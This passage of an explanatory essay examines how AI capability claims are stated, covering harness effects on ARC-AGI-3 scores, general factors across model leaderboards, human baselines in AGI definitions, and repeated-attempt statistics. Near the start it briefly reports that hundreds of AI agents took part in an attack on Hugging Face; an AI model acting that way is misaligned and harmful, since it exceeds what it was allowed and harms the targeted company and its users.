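| They could have learned its trade if sent to the same workplace | yes | yes | yes |
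| They can still learn whatever it can learn | yes | uncertain | yes |
| They will act as it does in a new situation | only if chance and circumstances agree | no | only if chance and circumstances agree |

The bottom row concerns conduct, and a real incident provides some evidence on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into about 1,200 OpenAI agents. AFP reported in August that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Differences in the agents’ models or instructions may explain part of the difference in their conduct.

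### One model with two scores

The same model can get very different scores depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports one model's results with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and determines what the model can keep from one step to the next.

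With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed the record when a game became long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
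|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still about 36 points. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long records.

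These scores belong to a model in a particular set-up, because the weights can't play a game until software connects them to it. Comparing scores from different set-ups can therefore be unfair. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did the same. But Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7 per cent. Astra still led on that harness, but by about 55 points rather than 92.

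It is unclear which harness best measures Astra's intelligence. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, which also allows fair comparisons between companies. But nobody tests people by erasing their thoughts between moves and leaving them only their notes. A man with severe memory loss might do badly at chess under those conditions and still be good at working out a position.

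How much of a score can be credited to the model also depends on what the harness adds. If the harness contained hints about the games, some of the credit for a high score would belong to whoever wrote them, as Chollet argues about programs with built-in knowledge. Preserving Astra's own reasoning adds no hints about any game, so the higher score is reasonable evidence of what the model can do when it keeps that reasoning. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run computer programs as it played, and ARC Prize says those results describe the combined performance of the model and its tools.

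The word "agent" can hide such differences. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the word has no standard definition, and that researchers use it both for systems that only call tools and for systems that pursue long plans of their own. Two agents on the same leaderboard may therefore differ in their models, harnesses, or both.

### What a population of models is

Since *g* describes differences within a population, researchers who look for a similar factor in AI have to decide what belongs in the population. The Astra table contains twelve scores from one model. A researcher could treat them as twelve test-takers, as one test-taker with twelve results, or as two systems, each tested at six levels of effort.

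In an early paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac studied language models much as psychologists study people. They collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, and a common factor accounted for much of the pattern. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor. The scores don't show whether the factor indicates general intelligence or achievement, the question in the paper's subtitle, because a model may do well on a test either by reasoning or by having learned a lot of similar material.

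Later work has found much the same pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto report that a single component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in standard test scores among dozens of publicly available models. The research organisation Epoch AI goes a step further with its Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number based on many tests. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

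1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because different models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can place models on one scale even if they have few tests in common.

The index is useful for following progress, but anyone who uses it assumes that one number describes a model well enough. If two tests have the same difficulty and the same α, a model that scores 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other gets the same index as a model that scores 50 per cent on both. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for what a single number leaves out and found a second, smaller pattern in the scores. He called it "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models were comparatively strong at long tasks and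 weak at vision and mathematics.

That result also illustrates why models from one family aren't independent data points. They may share weights, training data and methods, so they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Models from different companies can also be dependent. *The Artificial Self* mentions that later AIs often claimed, wrongly, to be ChatGPT, partly because their training text included output from earlier models.

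A small example shows how this can change a correlation. Three unrelated models take tests in mathematics and law.

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.50. Suppose C is popular, and users publish 97 slightly altered versions of it with practically the same scores. The leaderboard then has 100 entries, and the correlation rises to 0.80. If users had altered A instead, the correlation would have fallen to 0.32. The apparent strength of the common factor depends on which model users preferred, even though no model has become more or less general.

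Statisticians can estimate how much information such a collection contains. If N models come in families of m, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. A hundred models in ten families of ten, with ρ = 0.8, are worth 100 / 8.2, or about 12. A study of several hundred models may therefore have much less evidence than its size suggests.

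Even if model families were independent, their scores could share a common factor because newer AI models usually benefit from more computing power and better data, which can raise scores on unrelated tests. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Ruan and his colleagues include this effect in their account, in which families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. A common factor across models might then largely measure how much developers spent on each one, and would not show that improving one ability in a model improves its others.

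Researchers could adapt the method biologists use for related species and compare each altered version with the model it came from. If extra training in programming repeatedly improved law scores too, across several model families, that would be better evidence of a shared ability than a correlation between programming and law scores on a leaderboard. But the method requires a reliable family tree, and companies often don't disclose which earlier model, or whose output, they used to make a new one.

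## Which humans and which machines a capability claim compares

A claim that AI has reached human level compares a machine with a human without specifying which machine or which human. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), addresses which human is meant. People often define general intelligence in a machine as the ability to do almost any mental task that a human can do, but "a human" is ambiguous. If it means the best expert at each task, or one person who is competent at everything, then nobody has general intelligence, including Einstein, who couldn't speak Mandarin.

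### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

Chen and colleagues conclude that current large language models already have general intelligence. Their argument, which Johnson sets out for the University of California, runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each.
2. Individual human beings have it.
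3. So a standard that no individual human meets is a standard for something else.
4. Perfection, a body and a human-like way of thinking aren't necessary either. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.
5. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they do, and we may judge machines in the same way.
6. Language models hold conversations, solve olympiad problems at gold-medal standard and answer PhD-level questions in several fields.
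7. So "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

They add that revolutionary discoveries would be evidence of superhuman ability, which few people have shown and which general intelligence doesn't require.

If ordinary adults have general intelligence, it can't require anything that every adult lacks, such as the combined skills of humanity. (Those who think human intelligence is essentially collective would reject the comparison with individuals.) But it could still require the ability to learn new skills, not just the skills someone already has. The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* suggests that an artificial general intelligence needn't already know Karakalpak, a language of Uzbekistan, but must be able to learn it, as Einstein could presumably have learned Mandarin. A critic can therefore accept that the standard must be one that individuals meet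 and still doubt that a language model meets it, because a model normally doesn't carry what a user teaches it in one conversation into the next.

It is also doubtful whether evidence of intelligence in humans carries over to machines. In one test, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. Seeming less human didn't make the people less intelligent, so the test partly measures something other than intelligence. A test result may also be weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue about IQ.

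Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects more radically that a language model's known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, already explains its behaviour, so we need not credit it with intelligence. He thinks we have no such alternative explanation for people's behaviour. By that reasoning, though, a complete account of the brain would take away our reason for calling people intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also falls well short of explaining how it solves an olympiad problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers who wrote the *Nature* comment, says that nobody yet understands why the models succeeded.

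The machine side of the comparison gets less attention. The evidence about "current LLMs" comes from different models. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but other models achieved the first gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. If no single model did everything on the list, the argument relies on the combined abilities of several machines, even though it doesn't require the same of humans. A single model could probably supply all the evidence by late 2026, but someone would have to test one to show this.

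### A grab bag and a stricter standard

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the question itself is flawed. In *Turing cycles*, he objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term many people use for superintelligence. He also calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so he thinks AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

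Magnus is right that no single quantity settles the comparison. Present models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the result depends on how the tasks are weighted. As with the four aliens, the weighting would stop mattering only if one side did at least as well at every task.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue for a stricter standard in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, even in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores don't establish this because developers can train systems on the tests or on similar material. They cite medical models that stay accurate when key information is missing, which suggests that the models weren't using it. The same models become unstable after small changes to the questions. They also describe an experiment in which models and people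 often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently.

This is good evidence that equal scores can conceal different abilities, and an individual could meet the standard. Their economic evidence is less relevant. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that figure depends on how businesses use AI as well as on what any system can do. They also ask for reliability without saying how reliable people are. People misremember and make careless mistakes too, so a fair test would put the same altered questions to people and machines.

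### Human standards in current definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side is allowed. He tests the claim that AI has arrived because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Of the five families of definition he compares, only the one based on task performance supports the claim. He scored it alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result illustrates how much the definition matters but doesn't settle whether the claim is true now.

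*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard and explicitly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know. Its test covers ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and hearing, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but no points for storing new long-term memories.

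Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores using averages that penalise gaps more heavily. With a geometric mean, for example, GPT-5's score falls from 57 to 0, because a zero in any one ability makes the whole score zero. Neither number is simply a measure of GPT-5's distance from a person, but the ordinary average is better for following progress, and the geometric mean is closer to the idea that an adult who could never remember anything new would be severely impaired.

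A standard meant for one adult can end up combining the abilities of several. Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that well-educated people frequently have, but few people may have all of them. If 90 per cent of such adults passed each of the test's ten parts, and the parts were unrelated, only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) would pass all ten. Human abilities correlate, so the true share would be higher, but a blind professor, for example, would still lose marks for vision.

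Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an influential scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They put the language models of the time at its first level, "Emerging". The next level, "Competent", requires performance at least equal to the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks. The word "skilled" makes this much harder than matching the typical person, who is worse at accounting than the median accountant and worse at translation than the median translator.

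A 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute uses an even stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. This forecast is compatible with Chen and colleagues' claim that AGI is already here, because a machine could match an individual decades before it could outperform leading professionals in all those occupations.

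| Source | Human standard | Could one person meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | An individual human | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, on ten abilities | Some could |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | The median skilled adult, on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Hardly anyone |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |

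A government that wants to know when machines could replace most office workers needs something like the institute's definition, the hardest standard, because the workers it cares about are specialists. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every such definition involves a judgement about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work. The plural "systems" also allows a different machine for each job.

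### What "humans solve 100 per cent" means

The human scores reported for some AI tests can have the same ambiguity. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, the average human score was 60 per cent, yet each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people within two attempts. The human score is therefore 60 per cent for the average person, but 100 per cent for a composite that counts a puzzle as solved if anyone solved it.

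The 100 per cent was partly a result of how the organisers selected the puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidates on 407 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them could solve. Suppose that one person in five can solve a certain puzzle and that ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.62.

A puzzle that defeats 80 per cent of people would therefore probably pass the filter and count towards the 100 per cent.

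ARC Prize (2025) says that its two-attempt rule for humans matches the one for AI. But a machine has to solve every puzzle itself to score 100 per cent, while the composite human score can count a different pair of people for each puzzle. A machine that scored 70 per cent would be ahead of the average test-taker but 30 points behind the composite human score.

The average is also an imperfect guide to the typical person. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* notes that the test-takers weren't a representative sample. They were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on was recorded as failing it. The figures may therefore understate what people could do if they persisted. They also depend on how the average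 is calculated. For the puzzles that survived selection, people solved 66 per cent of the grids they attempted, but the success rate was 75 per cent when each puzzle counted equally.

The same paper also gives a combined score for machines. In a 2020 competition on an earlier set of puzzles, the best program solved 20 per cent, but the teams' programs together solved 49 per cent. Chollet and colleagues took the larger figure as a sign that too many puzzles were open to brute-force search. They were right not to treat it as AI's score, because no program had achieved it. By the same reasoning, the human figure of 100 per cent isn't any person's score, though it is a useful check that people can solve the puzzles.

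ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which Astra's score depended so much on its harness, raises the same problem. The ARC Prize Foundation writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that "humans can solve 100% of the environments". According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two of about ten members of the public beat each game, and typically five or more did. Developers had also tested each game on outside players before accepting it. If only five of the ten beat a typical game, the average player would beat about half the games.

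The scoring uses a different human standard. As *Schema* (2026) describes it, an AI system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time, with a quadratic penalty for using more. A system that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets (1/2)², or 25 per cent, for that level. ARC Prize originally took the second-best player as the baseline and later switched to the median player. If the second-best player needed 20 moves and the median player 40, the switch alone would raise the score of a system that needed 40 from 25 to 100 per cent. In practice, ARC Prize reports that this and another change raised scores by only about half a point.

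So a machine that scores 100 per cent has roughly matched the median player's efficiency, which is much closer to the standard of a typical person than the slogan about humans suggests. It still needn't match any one player, because the median player may differ from level to level.

Guidance on such comparisons appeared in 2025. Kevin Wei and colleagues argued that researchers should collect human baselines more rigorously and report them more openly, and offered a checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks for details that would help with any human comparison:

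- how many people took part, what qualifications they had, and how researchers recruited them;
- what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- which summary of their scores the report uses, with a reason if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

The ARC-AGI-2 paper does well on the number of people, their backgrounds and their pay. Its 100 per cent figure would need a justification under the last item. The need for the puzzles to be solvable is a good justification for the figure, but not for using it as an average person's score.

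### Two, five or seventeen solved problems

Counts of what AI has achieved are just as easy to mix up. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped make known. Each attempt had limits of $300 and 72 hours, and the model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

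Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this success out because Astra's prices weren't public at the time and the software had therefore let it spend more than intended. They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five of the problems at least once, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that this isn't a benchmark score.

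| What is counted | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt each, within $300 | 2 |
| Astra, the same run, ignoring the price limit | 3 |
| Astra, at least one success in all of Epoch's attempts | 5 |
| Anyone, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The 17 out of 68, or 25 per cent, is not a score for AI, because the list includes solutions from anyone, and nobody outside the benchmark had to work within its limits. The cost per solution also depends on which attempts are counted. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per counted solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five.

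These results weaken one argument for a stricter standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems because some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. Bloom had made a similar criticism. He chose these 68 from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. But a success rate of 3 per cent supports the demand for reliability.

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on why a list of successes is hard to interpret: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. Companies may also leave out what the work cost and how much mathematicians helped. That help affects who deserves the credit. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announces that AI has solved a problem from another collection and congratulates two people, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price.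 In September 2026, Epoch changed its policy on problems that people and AI solve together, according to its *Open Problems*.

### Repeated attempts and combined scores

Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 30 per cent of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972.

A model that has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so someone could report either figure. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is about 6 in a million. A mathematician looking for one proof may care only about the 97 per cent, but a hospital can't treat a patient ten times and keep the best result.

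The 97 per cent is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Lean can check formal proofs. For a medical diagnosis there may be no quick check, and a doctor who picks one of the ten answers at random is right only 30 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent therefore more accurately describes the performance of the model together with a reliable checker.

The calculation also assumes that the model has the same chance on every attempt at every problem. If it always solves 30 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, ten attempts still give 30 per cent. Astra's results lie between these two cases. It solved one conjecture in six attempts out of six and another in four out of four, and these two account for 10 of its 14 successes. It solved two others in only one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 further conjectures and solved none of them. More attempts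 produced more solutions, but far too few to suggest that Astra would eventually solve every conjecture.

People should be given the same number of attempts as the machine, and the same help checking answers. A student with a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve about 97 per cent of them with ten independent attempts and a checker to pick out correct answers. Comparing a machine's best of ten attempts with a person's single attempt therefore measures the difference in test conditions as much as the difference in ability.

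Claims that "AI can" do something often combine different models as well. In the second round of the First Proof project, four AI systems attempted ten research problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. Adamczewski and Bloom cite this as a sign that the problems may be too easy for current systems. But we can infer from the total alone only that the best system passed between two and seven. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems that Epoch gives to models from several companies, with four runs per problem. Any AI solution that a mathematician confirms raises the number on the main chart. That number is a good record of what AI models have solved collectively, though it's possible that no single model solved all the problems counted.

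The best of several scores is also likely to be a lucky one. Suppose ten models take a 100-question test, and each would answer 60 per cent of questions correctly in the long run. Chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, so the highest of the ten would average about 67. If a journalist reports the best score on each of several tests as what "AI" can do, those combined scores may be higher than any real model's, even when all the models are equally good.

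The combined skills of several models become a real ability if someone builds a system that sends each task to the right model. A company with such a system can fairly advertise those combined skills, as long as it tests the whole system, including how often the system picks the wrong model.

### A form for stating a capability claim

A capability claim is much easier to check if it answers six questions.

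| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Bearer | Which model, person or set of them has the ability? |
| Reading | Is the claim about every member, the typical one, the average, the best, a composite or a group working together? |
| Tasks | Which tasks, and how did someone choose them? |
| Aids and attempts | What tools, time, money, human help and number of tries were allowed? |
| Reliability | How often does the bearer succeed under those conditions? |
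| Reference group | Whose performance is the comparison, and under what conditions? |

The claim that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 then becomes: *At least two of about ten members of the public, and typically five or more, beat each game without instructions, and the developers accepted only games that passed human testing.* This composite claim gives a range for people's success on a typical game and makes no comparison. It is less striking than the original, but readers won't mistake it for an individual's score.

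Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "a current AI system can autonomously resolve open problems of genuine mathematical interest". The system was a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which solved 2 of 68 selected conjectures (3 per cent). It worked without human guidance or internet access, but had mathematical software, a proof checker and an offline library of papers. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The claim covers one model in one set-up. No mathematicians worked on the conjectures under the same limits, so the result doesn't show whether Astra is better or worse than a typical mathematician, who might solve none of them in 72 hours.

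The claim that language models have general intelligence if individual humans do needs the most rewriting, because its reference group changes from task to task: ordinary adults for conversation, medallists for olympiad problems and people with doctorates for scientific questions. A testable version with one individual on each side might read: *This named model, in one fixed set-up, does at least as well as a typical adult on a stated range of everyday and academic tasks, with the same aids and number of attempts, and makes serious mistakes no more often.* Someone who thinks general intelligence is the ability to learn would add tasks that are new to both the model and the adult, and compare how much practice each needs.
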